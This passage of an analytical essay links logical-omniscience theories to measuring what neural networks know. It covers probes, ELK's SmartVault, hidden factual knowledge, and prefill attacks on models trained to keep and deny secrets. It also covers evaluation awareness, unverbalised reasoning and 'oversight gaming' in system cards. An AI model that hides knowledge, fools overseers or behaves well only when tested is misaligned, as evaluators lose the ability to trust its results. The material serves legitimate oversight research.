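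Aaronson notes that the question of whether 432,150 is composite belongs to a family of questions that people find hard, but also to an easy family, questions about numbers ending in 0. He concludes that to know the answer, an agent must have a fast algorithm for some family that includes the question and must also recognise that the question belongs to that family.

Aaronson's example of a fixed problem is chess. No polynomial-time algorithm can play perfectly on boards of every size, but about 10^60 steps would be enough for the ordinary board. Because that number is a constant, complexity theory does not explain why someone who knows the rules cannot play perfectly. Aaronson replies that constants this large are rare in practice, and that we can rely on the general theory until we have a reason not to. That is sensible for choosing algorithms, but it doesn't help with a single number N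 and a single month. He grants that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and claims a solution only for the limiting case in which questions grow without bound.

### A threshold of a few seconds

Soysal (2024), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, uses an actual time limit. The argument starts from the common philosophical view that a belief is, or underlies, a disposition to act. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there when they want a beer. Soysal imagines Ola, who has never thought about 19,822 + 2 but would immediately answer 19,824. Soysal holds that Ola knows this before she does the sum, because she can already act on it. Ola may also know that her school has 6,299 students without knowing that this number is prime. She can order the right amount of equipment, but wouldn't know what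 to answer if someone asked whether the number is prime.

The model combines this idea with impossible worlds of the most permissive kind, in which any set of sentences may be true. At each world the agent has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when asked whether a sentence is true, and a threshold T, normally a few seconds, limits the time it can take. The worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs are those that meet two conditions:

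- Every sentence to which the algorithm answers "Yes" within T is true there.
- No sentence to which it answers "No" within T is true there.

As usual, the agent believes φ if φ is true in all these worlds. The agent knows φ under the same conditions, except that only the algorithm's correct answers count.

It follows that the agent believes φ exactly when its algorithm answers "Yes" to φ within T, and knows φ exactly when this answer is also correct. The world in which the only true sentences are those to which the algorithm answers "Yes" within T meets both conditions. Any sentence that is true in all the compatible worlds is therefore true in this one, so the algorithm must answer "Yes" to it within T.

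Soysal claims several improvements on earlier algorithmic models. The 1994 model of Halpern and colleagues does not require a time limit. That model and an earlier one by Rohit Parikh also tie knowledge to answering questions about sentences, but a baseball player may know where a ball will land well enough to catch it without being able to say where. Because Soysal's model identifies propositions with sets of worlds, "Yes" can stand for any behaviour that would suit a world where the proposition is true. Duc included time, but he defined a separate kind of knowledge for each number of time units and assumed that his agents could prove whatever they knew. Soysal objects that people often know mathematical facts because they remember them from a reliable source.

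The algorithm and the threshold determine which worlds are compatible, so the worlds contribute only a familiar account of learning, in which an agent still learns by ruling out worlds.

Requiring only that the particular answer be correct is also very weak, because a program that always answers "Yes" would then know every truth. The 1994 definition of soundness excludes such a program. Soysal accepts that knowledge requires more than true belief and suggests, for example, also requiring the algorithm to be right about φ in similar situations. A separate requirement, that logically competent agents answer "No" to the negation of whatever they answer "Yes" to, excludes the always-"Yes" program altogether.

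Such requirements must not bring back omniscience. If an agent knew every conclusion one simple step away from what it knows, repeating the step would give it every consequence. Soysal avoids this by counting the total time an agent needs. Suppose the time limit T is 5 seconds, and an agent needs 3 seconds to confirm φ and 3 more to confirm ψ. It knows each of them, but it may need over 6 seconds to confirm "φ and ψ", so it may not know the conjunction.

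The model gives the expected results in the two test cases. The person can confirm within a few seconds that 13 × 17 = 221 and so knows it, while the computer cannot yet confirm that N has a prime factor below k. But if p and q are the factors of N and we ask the computer whether p × q = N, it can multiply them and answer "Yes" almost instantly. In this model, it therefore knows that p × q = N, even though it could not name p or q for another month. The eavesdropper who could confirm a guessed message but not find it was in the same position.

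In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) represent a single state of mind by several assignments of probabilities, one for each kind of choice the agent might face. As the agent's attention shifts, different "obvious" logical information becomes available. On this view, the computer could have the information that p × q = N when it has to check these two numbers, but lack it when it has to name the factors.

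### Already knowing or coming to know

Other logicians represent the reasoning itself. In *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (2021), Solaki develops logics in which each inference is an action that uses some of the agent's cognitive resources. The agent can apply a rule only if it has enough resources left, and each application changes what it knows. The resulting agents are competent but fallible. Solaki defends the approach with experimental evidence on the limits of human deduction, introspection and reasoning about other people, and extends it to groups that must communicate and reason to use what their members know.

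In a step-by-step model, neither the person nor the computer knows the answer beforehand. The person comes to know the product by multiplying, and the computer would come to know the factors by computing them if it could run for a month. Soysal instead distinguishes short calculations from long ones, so the person knows the product before starting to multiply.

Soysal objects that step-by-step models leave out knowledge that people can already use. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet whenever it rains, can immediately say that the streets are wet. It would be odd to claim that they did not believe this until someone asked. The objection is convincing if the goal is to explain what people do, but the step-by-step description is more useful if the goal is to know how much work an agent has done, as it is for Pass.

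Soysal also argues that the number of steps in a derivation is a poor measure of difficulty. A person may remember a theorem with a very long proof, or fail to find a three-line proof because there are too many possible steps to try. Soysal grants that Solaki's models can avoid this problem, at least for single steps, if the rules available to an agent are the ones it would quickly think to apply.

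The effort a calculation takes also depends on the method. Someone who notices that 13 × 17 is (15 − 2)(15 + 2) needs only to work out 225 − 4, which is quicker than the school method. *The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup, 2025) proposes a framework that models the effort of an agent's inferences as she carries out a task using her chosen strategy. Estrup argues that logic and epistemology alone cannot explain which consequences an agent can access, and that a full explanation would also need the study of meaning and language use, the theories of computation and information, and the philosophy of mind. On this view, the effort needed to work out 13 × 17 may depend on the person, the task and the strategy.

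### How easy is "easily"?

The obvious objection to Soysal's model is that "easily" is vague. A few seconds of thought clearly counts as easy and three weeks clearly doesn't, but the model doesn't determine whether ten minutes does. Aaronson mentions the same difficulty and adds that having met a fact before doesn't indicate how quickly someone can recognize it as true. Most people have seen that 91 is composite but may need a moment to remember it, whereas they can say at once that 83,190 is composite, although they have probably never thought about it.

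Following Stalnaker, Soysal replies that what counts as knowledge depends on the context. In a quiz with a one-second limit, a person who needs three seconds to compute 13 × 17 may not count as knowing the answer. A baseball player who would need three hours to calculate where the ball will land does not know where it will land, because the answer would come too late to be useful.

This suggests a non-arbitrary threshold T, the time the agent has before it must act. But if nobody needs the factors of N until next year, a computer that could find them in a month would already know them before it began to look. Soysal avoids this result by keeping T to a few seconds, but then the need to act no longer explains the choice of T. In a few seconds, a fast computer can also carry out far more steps than a person could in a lifetime.

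Hawke and colleagues avoid having to decide how much computation may count as knowing by studying knowledge apart from anyone's ability to compute. They hold that a person who knows that Jones is horrendously late must know that Jones is late, however badly they reason, because the second fact is part of the first. Their logic leaves open whether the person knows what 13 × 17 is.

They also give a reason not to treat whatever an agent could work out as something it already knows. Beth knows one theorem because her tutor told her. She also believes a second one, which is false, because her usually reliable professor told her. When she works out that the two are inconsistent, she reasonably begins to doubt the first, so her further reasoning makes her lose her knowledge of it.

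Another option is to state the time. In Duc's notation, Kⁿ_i φ means that agent i, if asked about φ, can reliably derive the answer "Yes" within n units of time. Soysal finds it counterintuitive to have infinitely many kinds of knowledge when we seem to have only one. For machines this is a minor drawback, and the same measure would suit a language model that answers correctly only after long reasoning. We can say that the person can find the product within five seconds and the computer can find the factors within a month, without using the word "easily". The description must also specify the task, since the same computer needs a month to find p and q but almost no time to check them.

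## Measuring what a neural network knows, 2020 to 2026

A neural network is harder to examine than a person who can tell us the answer to 13 × 17, or a factor-searching program whose code we can read. It turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called activations. Training automatically sets the billions of constants in this arithmetic, so nobody writes the procedure the network follows. Its activations may represent a fact that is missing from its answers.

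*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A network predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

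The network has to take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, so Christiano and colleagues find it natural to say that the network "knows" about it. They want to train an extra part, the reporter, to use the network's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious method, training the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds where the network represents the diamond as being and puts that into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers in the simple cases, but when the thief has fooled the camera, the translator answers "No" and the simulator answers "Yes". Training on the simple cases therefore does not clearly favour the translator. If people mislabel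 even a few of those cases, the simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Even the direct translator has to do some computation. In one of the report's examples, people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the network records what is at each point in space. The translator has to search these points for the diamond and then decide which human description fits its position.

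### Asking, sampling and probing

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes some form of asking the model what it thinks as the most common way to study what a network encodes. This is easy with a language model, which continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can ask for the capital of France and check whether the reply is Paris. But the reply may depend on how we phrase the question, and a correct reply may be a lucky guess.

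Researchers can also sample many answers and count how often a correct one turns up. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Always taking the most probable token produces a single answer, called the greedy answer. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities can produce a different answer each time. Sampling works poorly for rare answers. An answer with a 0.3% chance of appearing in each sample is still missing after 1,000 samples about 5% of the time.

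Unlike either of these methods, a probe uses the network's internal activations. It is a small model that researchers train to predict an answer from them. The simplest common kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum s, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 3 gives about 95%. Researchers train the probe on activations for which they already know the right answer, adjusting its weights until its probabilities fit those answers.

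### Answers a model recognises but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used all three methods to test whether language models contain more factual knowledge than they express. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method S, which gives a number S(q, a) to each candidate answer a to a question q. A model's knowledge for that question is

the number of pairs (a, b) with S(q, a) > S(q, b), divided by the number of all pairs,

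where a is a correct answer and b is a plausible wrong one. We can call this the ranking score. In the full definition, the score for a fact is an average over different phrasings of the question. The model knows the fact perfectly, relative to S, if the score is 1, so that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

External scoring methods use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that it writes "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal method is a linear probe, which reads the activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average ranking score than every external one.

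One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives some of the scores from Google's model Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
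| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Ranking score | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to generate "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but "Volvo Buses" is no more likely than any of them, so ranking by probability gets 3/8 of the pairs right. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so by that measure the model counts as knowing the answer perfectly, although it would usually reply "BMW".

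The experiment used about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a book's author. The three models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, and another language model judged which were correct. If the reference answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it.

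The probe scored higher on average than the best external method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as between scores of 0.5 and 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Of the three external methods, asking the model whether an answer was true worked best throughout. These models can often recognise an answer that they are unlikely to produce, just as the computer can quickly check that p × q = N but needs a month to find p and q.

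For about 7% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct and the model had less than a 1% chance of generating the reference answer, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues see this as a limit on improving a model by sampling many answers, because a correct answer can't be selected if the model never generates it.

I find the evidence for some hidden knowledge convincing, but the 40% figure depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but they could test only three. They also trained the probe on about 2,000 labelled questions and gave the external methods no such training. A better way of asking might narrow the gap.

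The ranking score is also lenient. In the Volvo example, the probe gives "Volvo" a probability of only 8% and "Volvo Buses" less than 50%. Anyone who used the probe to judge each answer separately would reject both, even though the ranking is perfect.

In the rankings with an added reference answer, that answer comes from a database, while its competitors come from the model and may include invented names. A probe could get some of these rankings right by preferring names of real people and companies. Another of the paper's tests avoids this problem by selecting only among answers that the model generated. On average, the greedy answer was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the sample that the model was most likely to generate and 23.7% for the sample that the probe selected. The activations do seem to contain extra information about which answers are correct, but the benefit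 in this test is small. With the reference answers added, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, because the method needs a lot of computation. They also didn't check related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France knows that Paris is in France.

### Secrets that researchers put there

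A fact about a record label is knowledge that a model fails to express. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied knowledge that a model denies having. They trained language models to use a secret and to conceal it when asked, so that they could check any method for uncovering secrets against the right answer. There were three kinds of model:

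- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The word does not appear in its training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints there.
- One obeys an extra instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but does not reveal what the instruction is. The instruction is in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few other symbols.
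- One answers every question as if the user were a woman, or in another version a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

Before looking for the secrets, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models used them. For example, they gave the gender model two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as untrained ones that had the secret in their prompt. This is better evidence that a model knows something than a probe's success alone, because it shows that the fact affects what the model does.

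A second, smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret from the results of one method at a time. Some methods needed only the secret-keeping model's input and output. In a prefill attack, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, hoping that its training to keep secrets applied only when it was writing as the assistant.

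Other methods examined the activations. The logit lens applies the model's last step to activations from an earlier layer, to show which tokens those activations already make likely. It could bring up words related to women when the gender model denied knowing that the user was a woman. Another method breaks the activations down into a limited number of features that people can interpret. Neither method needs a probe trained to detect the particular secret.

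Methods that used only the model's input and output, especially prefill attacks, did best in all three settings. Reading activations also consistently helped the auditor, but less. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know something, and an auditor may be able to get the truth out of it without examining its internals.

The auditors had a considerable advantage, however, over someone inspecting an ordinary model, who does not know whether it has a secret at all. They knew what kind of secret to look for, and in the gender test they chose between two answers. The secrets had also been added recently, although the researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data for the word and gender models to keep the secrets from leaving unrealistically obvious traces.

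For the model with the Base64 instruction, Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that could not decode Base64. Otherwise the auditor might have worked out the instruction itself, and its success would have shown nothing about the model.

### When the probe does the work

The same objection applies to probes, because a probe may compute something that the network does not. Suppose a network reads the results of two coin tosses and stores them in two activations, a and b, which are 1 for heads and 0 for tails. We want to know whether it also represents the fact that the coins differ. A linear probe cannot separate the cases, because no weighted sum of a and b is higher in both cases where the coins differ than in both cases where they match. A slightly larger probe that can multiply activations can calculate a + b − 2ab, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. This probe always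 gives the right answer, but the network itself may never have compared the coins.

With enough computing power, a probe could extract from the activations almost anything that the input determines. For example, if a network stored a 1024-bit number N, a probe with unlimited computing power could return the factors of N.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised control tasks to test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the network. Suppose a probe predicts from a network's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb. For the control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control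 task. A probe that scores 97% on nouns and verbs and 93% on random labels has a selectivity of only 4 points, so its 97% is poor evidence that the network encodes the distinction. They found that linear probes were generally more selective than larger ones.

A control task detects memorisation, but it can miss a probe that calculates the answer. The probe that computes a + b − 2ab needs very few weights, so it might do badly on random labels for thousands of words and still compare the coins itself, rather than read the comparison from the network.

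Later experiments address the objection in other ways. Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts they tested out of the probe's training data. The probe also has only a few thousand weights, so it is very unlikely to have learned facts such as who married whom. They also used it to rank several answers to the same question, because a probe that classifies single statements might detect only how uncertain the model is, and a model can be sure that one answer is wrong without knowing which is right.

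Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe how its answers change. Gekhman and colleagues cite work in which such a change made a model answer correctly where it had previously failed. If changing the activation that a probe reads also changes the model's answers in the expected way, the model uses that activation, regardless of what the probe itself computes. Cywiński and colleagues made a similar check on the secrets in their study.

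None of this establishes exactly how much computation a probe should be allowed to do. The SmartVault's direct translator has to search every point in space to report where the diamond is, which a linear probe could not do. If we forbid all computation, we may miss facts that the network represents in an unfamiliar form, but if we allow too much, we credit the network with facts that the probe worked out.

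### Information for a limited observer

One response is to state the limit and make it part of the measurement. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, did this by modifying Claude Shannon's theory of information. Shannon measured how much one quantity X reduces uncertainty about another quantity Y for an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues limit the observer to a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X gives about Y is

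I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

To calculate H_V(Y | X), we give each predictor in V the value of X, and it assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. Its penalty is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it assigned to the true value. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can reach, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without X.

In the coin example, Y is whether the coins differ, which is equally likely to be true or false. Without the activations, the best prediction is 1/2, so H_V(Y) = −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. A linear probe given a and b cannot improve on 1/2, so its penalty is also 1 bit, and the usable information is 0. If V also contains probes that can multiply activations, the penalty on the same activations can be as close to 0 as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit.

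Suppose another activation is 1 in 90% of the cases where the coins differ and in 10% of the cases where they match. The best linear probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "differ" when the activation is 1 and to "match" when it is 0. Its average penalty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so about 0.53 bits are usable.

Under Shannon's theory, processing X can never add information about Y. But if a later layer calculates a + b − 2ab and stores the result in an activation, the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues point out that computation can create usable information, which fits the way networks extract more informative features from layer to layer. Computation can also reduce it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encrypting a text, which makes it less usable to a given observer, while decrypting it makes it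 more usable. The paper also notes that if V contains all possible functions, the measure is the same as Shannon's.

Usable information also depends on which variable is observed and which is predicted. An efficient observer who knows two secret primes can predict their product, but one who knows only the product has very little usable information about the primes.

The measure is an average over many cases. For a single case, we can subtract the penalty of the best predictor that sees X from the penalty of the best one that does not. When the 90% activation is right, this gives 1 + log₂ 0.9, or about 0.85 bits. When it is wrong, this gives 1 + log₂ 0.1, or about −2.32 bits, which is negative because the observer would have done better to ignore the activation. With nine right cases for every wrong one, the average is again 0.53 bits.

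Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be estimated reliably from a limited number of examples, even when X consists of very many numbers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information to compare networks. One way to compare two networks is to join part of one to part of the other with a small connecting piece, called a stitcher, and see whether the combination works. A stitcher of unlimited complexity would be as misleading as an unlimited probe, so the choice of V limits the stitcher's complexity.

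The result depends heavily on the choice of family V, which the formula does not determine. But anyone who reports usable information has to name the family, which a bare claim that a network "encodes" a fact leaves out.

Epiplexity is another recent measure and, unlike usable information, does not require a question Y. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines it as the amount of structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Among the models that run within this limit, we choose the one that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with its help. Epiplexity is the length of this model, and the length of the encoded data measures what the observer cannot predict.

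Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and we toss it a million times. A model that records this bias might take 50 bits, and it lets us encode the tosses in about 469,000 bits instead of a million. The epiplexity of the tosses is then only about 50 bits, because they have almost no structure apart from the bias. Pictures of animals contain much more structure for a network to learn, but shuffling their pixels at random makes them unpredictable, and a network trained on the shuffled pictures develops no complex features.

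Epiplexity could measure how much there is to learn from a collection of texts, but not whether a model trained on them knows a particular fact, such as who made the Volvo B58. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also cautions that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any given new task.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

AI companies also make claims about what their models know. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report dated November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), one of the report's main findings is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested, than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. This matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would look safer than it is.

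Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and once asked the researchers to be honest about what was happening. Signs that a model recognises a test can also appear in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for passages in which the model considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Awareness of alignment tests is one form of metagaming. OpenAI took the word from tabletop games, in which a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

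Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised it to emphasise that the company measures metagaming only as it appears in the model's written chain of thought. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found awareness of testing in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length.

These counts have a weakness that the experiments on factual questions avoid. "This is a test" is always true during a test, so a model that wrote it every time would never be wrong. The remark's strength as evidence depends on how often the model writes it in ordinary use as well as in tests, so we need to know both rates.

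The counts may also miss cases, since a model can use information without writing it down. In one example from the GPT-6 Astra card, a user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about something else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a desk and a mug by a window, but it answered correctly. When its reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

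The UK AI Security Institute also measured how hard a mathematics problem GPT-6 Astra could solve without writing any reasoning. It put the limit at problems of about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do this much reasoning in its activations could presumably also recognise a test without writing that it has. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so, and expects its successors to always be aware of them unless OpenAI changes course.

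Researchers might detect silent awareness of testing by training a probe to distinguish activations recorded in tests from those recorded in ordinary use. But the two kinds of prompt differ in many ways, and the probe might learn to recognise artificial wording even if the model had not inferred from it that it was being tested. A change in behaviour would be better evidence. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. In those cases, as with the trained secrets, the model uses the information.

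## Extractors and knowledge algorithms applied to the same network

When asked who makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B usually answers BMW, although a probe that read its activations ranked both correct answers first. Whether Gemma knows the maker depends on which result we count, and logicians and cryptographers use different rules to decide. Their papers concern protocols and distributed systems, so the papers don't draw the conclusions about neural networks below, which are inferred from their definitions.

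| Definition | What the network knows | When the result must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic knowledge | A statement φ, if its own answering procedure returns "Yes" when asked about φ | Never, unless we also require soundness |
| Relative knowledge | A value, relative to a named program M, if M reads the network's state and returns the value | In every state the system can reach, though M may return "?" instead |
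| Extraction | A witness, if an efficient program obtains it by exchanging messages with the network | For every network that passes the verifier's test often enough |

Suppose a network receives the number 77. It has algorithmic knowledge that 77 has a factor below 10 if it answers "Yes" when asked whether 77 has one. It knows a factor relative to a particular probe if that probe reads 7 from its activations. It knows a factor in the cryptographers' sense if an extractor can get 7 or 11 from it.

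### Dividing a network into algorithm and data

To apply the 1994 definition, we have to divide the network's local state into an algorithm A and data ℓ. Halpern and colleagues admit that there is more than one way to do this, and there are at least three for a language model.

- A is only the program that does the arithmetic, and the weights and the prompt are data.
- A includes the weights, and only the prompt is data.
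- A also includes the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, and the data are what the user types.

If the model samples its answers at random, we can add the random choices to the state, as Halpern and Pucella did with coin tosses.

The network gives the same answer however we divide it between the algorithm A and its data, but soundness depends on the division. If A is only the arithmetic, it must be sound for every set of weights the network might have, including those from early in training, when it produced nonsense. Hardly any network would meet that requirement. If A includes the weights, soundness covers one trained model on every possible prompt. If A also includes the standing instructions, soundness covers one product built on that model.

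When judging a finished model, it makes sense to include the weights in the algorithm A, because users change the prompt and not the weights. For studying what a network learns in training, it is better to treat the weights as data, since training then gives the same agent more information.

### Prompting, probing and fine-tuning

A single prompt runs the network's own answering procedure, so it tests algorithmic knowledge. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) warns that prompting can miss much of what a model's weights contain, because a model outputs only what seems relevant to the prompt and because prompts that cover everything are hard to devise.

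A program that sends many prompts and combines the replies is closer to an extractor. Bellare and Goldreich's extractor may specify any partial conversation, including messages the prover never sent, and receive the prover's next message. Cywiński and colleagues did the same in their prefill attacks, writing the start of a model's reply and letting the model continue it.

Rewinding is also easy with many language models, because anyone can send the same conversation again with a different last message. If a model ran the square-root protocol and used the same z after each restart, a user could get its secret the same way as with the faulty smart card.

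A probe serves as the named program M in relative knowledge. Strictly, most probes are only belief generators, because a knowledge generator must never return a wrong value. A probe comes closer to being a knowledge generator if it returns "?" whenever its probability for the best answer is below a threshold such as 99%.

Bellare and Goldreich explain informally that a prover knows a solution if it "can be modified" to output the solution. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further, fits this description. Their formal definition, however, allows only programs that converse with the prover. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so it may add the knowledge being tested for, a risk their extractor avoids. If researchers train a network to answer "7" when asked for a factor of 77, its answer is no evidence of what it knew before. They can train it on other numbers instead,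 but it may learn to factor 77 from that training.

The definitions also differ in what the extracting algorithm may see. Fischer and Zuck's generator reads the whole local state, including private inputs. Bellare and Goldreich do not give their extractor the prover's private input or coin tosses. They argue that a proof of knowledge should capture what the prover demonstrates in the conversation, not everything it knows. By that standard, a successful probe reveals something about the network that the network itself has not demonstrated.

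The kind of access an extractor needs can depend on the kind of secret. *Classical proofs of quantum knowledge* (2020) considers a prover that holds a quantum state but exchanges only classical messages with the verifier. An extractor limited to those messages would have difficulty recovering the state, since the messages don't contain quantum states. An extractor that reads only a network's text might fail for a similar reason if the network represents a fact in a form that never appears in that text.

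### A factor from yes-or-no answers

Knowing statements and knowing values can be very close. Let F_k be the statement that N has a factor between 2 and k, and suppose that for some N that is the product of two primes, a network correctly says whether F_k is true for every k. For N = 77, the smaller prime is at most 8, because 9 × 9 is already 81. Three questions are enough to find it:

1. Is there a factor between 2 and 5? No, so the smaller prime is 6, 7 or 8.
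2. Is there one between 2 and 7? Yes, so it is 6 or 7.
3. Is there one between 2 and 6? No, so it is 7.

Dividing 77 by 7 gives 11. Each question roughly halves the range, so factoring a 1024-bit product of two 512-bit primes takes about 512 questions, and the network never has to output a factor.

If factoring is hard, no efficient network can answer these questions for all large N. But an efficient network might answer them for a particular N whose factors appeared in its training data, just as a prover can have a square root without being able to find square roots in general.

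By the extraction standard, the network knows the factor even before the first question, because a short program can get the factor from it. The network also knows the factor relative to a generator that asks it the 512 questions. The questioner starts with only N. After 100 questions, about 2^412 candidates remain, and the questioner cannot name the factor until the range has shrunk much further.

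Under algorithmic knowledge, with N = 77, the network knows F_7 and may also know the negation of F_6 if we ask about it. Together these imply that 7 is a factor. But the network's answering procedure may still return "?" when asked whether 7 is a factor, since an agent need not algorithmically know the consequences of what it knows.

The two verdicts suit different purposes. Someone who wants to keep the factors secret should treat the network as knowing them. Limiting each user to 100 questions would not help much, because six users could take turns and share the answers. Someone who wants to predict whether the network will decrypt a message by itself should care more about whether it can state a factor when it needs one.

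The search also shows how the definitions treat mistakes. If each answer is right with probability 99% and the errors are independent, all 512 are right with probability 0.99^512, or about 0.6%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority reduces the chance of an error to about one in 100,000 per question, and the search then succeeds about 99.5% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the network makes the same mistake every time. The program can check the factor it finds by dividing N by it, so it never has to return a wrong one. Yet by the 1994 definition, a single wrong answer makes the network's algorithm unsound.

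The method extends to any witness we can write in binary, if the network can answer questions about how a witness begins. For the square roots of 23 modulo 77, written with seven digits, we first ask whether some root begins with 1, and the answer is yes because 67 is 1000011. We then ask whether some root begins with 11, and continue one digit at a time until we have all seven digits. Since each question includes the digits already found, the digits cannot come from different roots. This avoids Fischer and Zuck's objection to defining knowledge of a value digit by digit.

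Conversely, anyone who has the smaller factor can answer every question about F_k by comparing it with k. For such a problem, a network that reliably answers all the relevant questions is almost as useful to an efficient questioner as one that yields a witness.

### "This is a test"

Other facts have no witness that anyone can check. For example, a network might say "this is a test" during a safety evaluation. By the definition of X, it algorithmically knows that this is a test, but so does a network that says it in every conversation. Soundness excludes the second network, provided someone can tell which conversations really are tests. Evaluators can tell this for the conversations they run.

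Halpern and Pucella's weight of evidence is a less strict measure. If a network makes the remark in 40% of tests and 2% of ordinary conversations, the remark gives "this is a test" a weight of 0.40/0.42, or about 0.95. If it makes the remark equally often in both, the weight is 0.5, so the remark is no evidence either way.

An extractor has little information to use here. Bellare and Goldreich require witnesses to be reasonably short but do not require them to be efficiently checkable, so we could stipulate that the witness is 1 for a test and 0 for an ordinary conversation. Either a program that always prints 1 or one that always prints 0 would then print the right witness, but the extractor could not check which. This difficulty led Halpern and colleagues to put the algorithm in the local state.

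A better substitute resembles Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol for numbers without square roots. An evaluator tosses a coin to decide whether to show the network a test or an ordinary conversation, then asks which it is. A network that guesses has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. Success would show that the network can tell tests from ordinary conversations when asked, but not that it had noticed a test while taking part in one.

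Failure would be much weaker evidence, because a network trained to hide the ability could answer at random. Proofs of knowledge have the same limitation. They protect a verifier from a prover that pretends to know something, and they work even if the prover wants to keep its witness secret. But a prover that deliberately fails passes no more often than the knowledge error allows, and in that case Bellare and Goldreich's definition requires nothing of the extractor. Cywiński and colleagues faced this problem with models that denied having secrets.

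### One wording works and another fails

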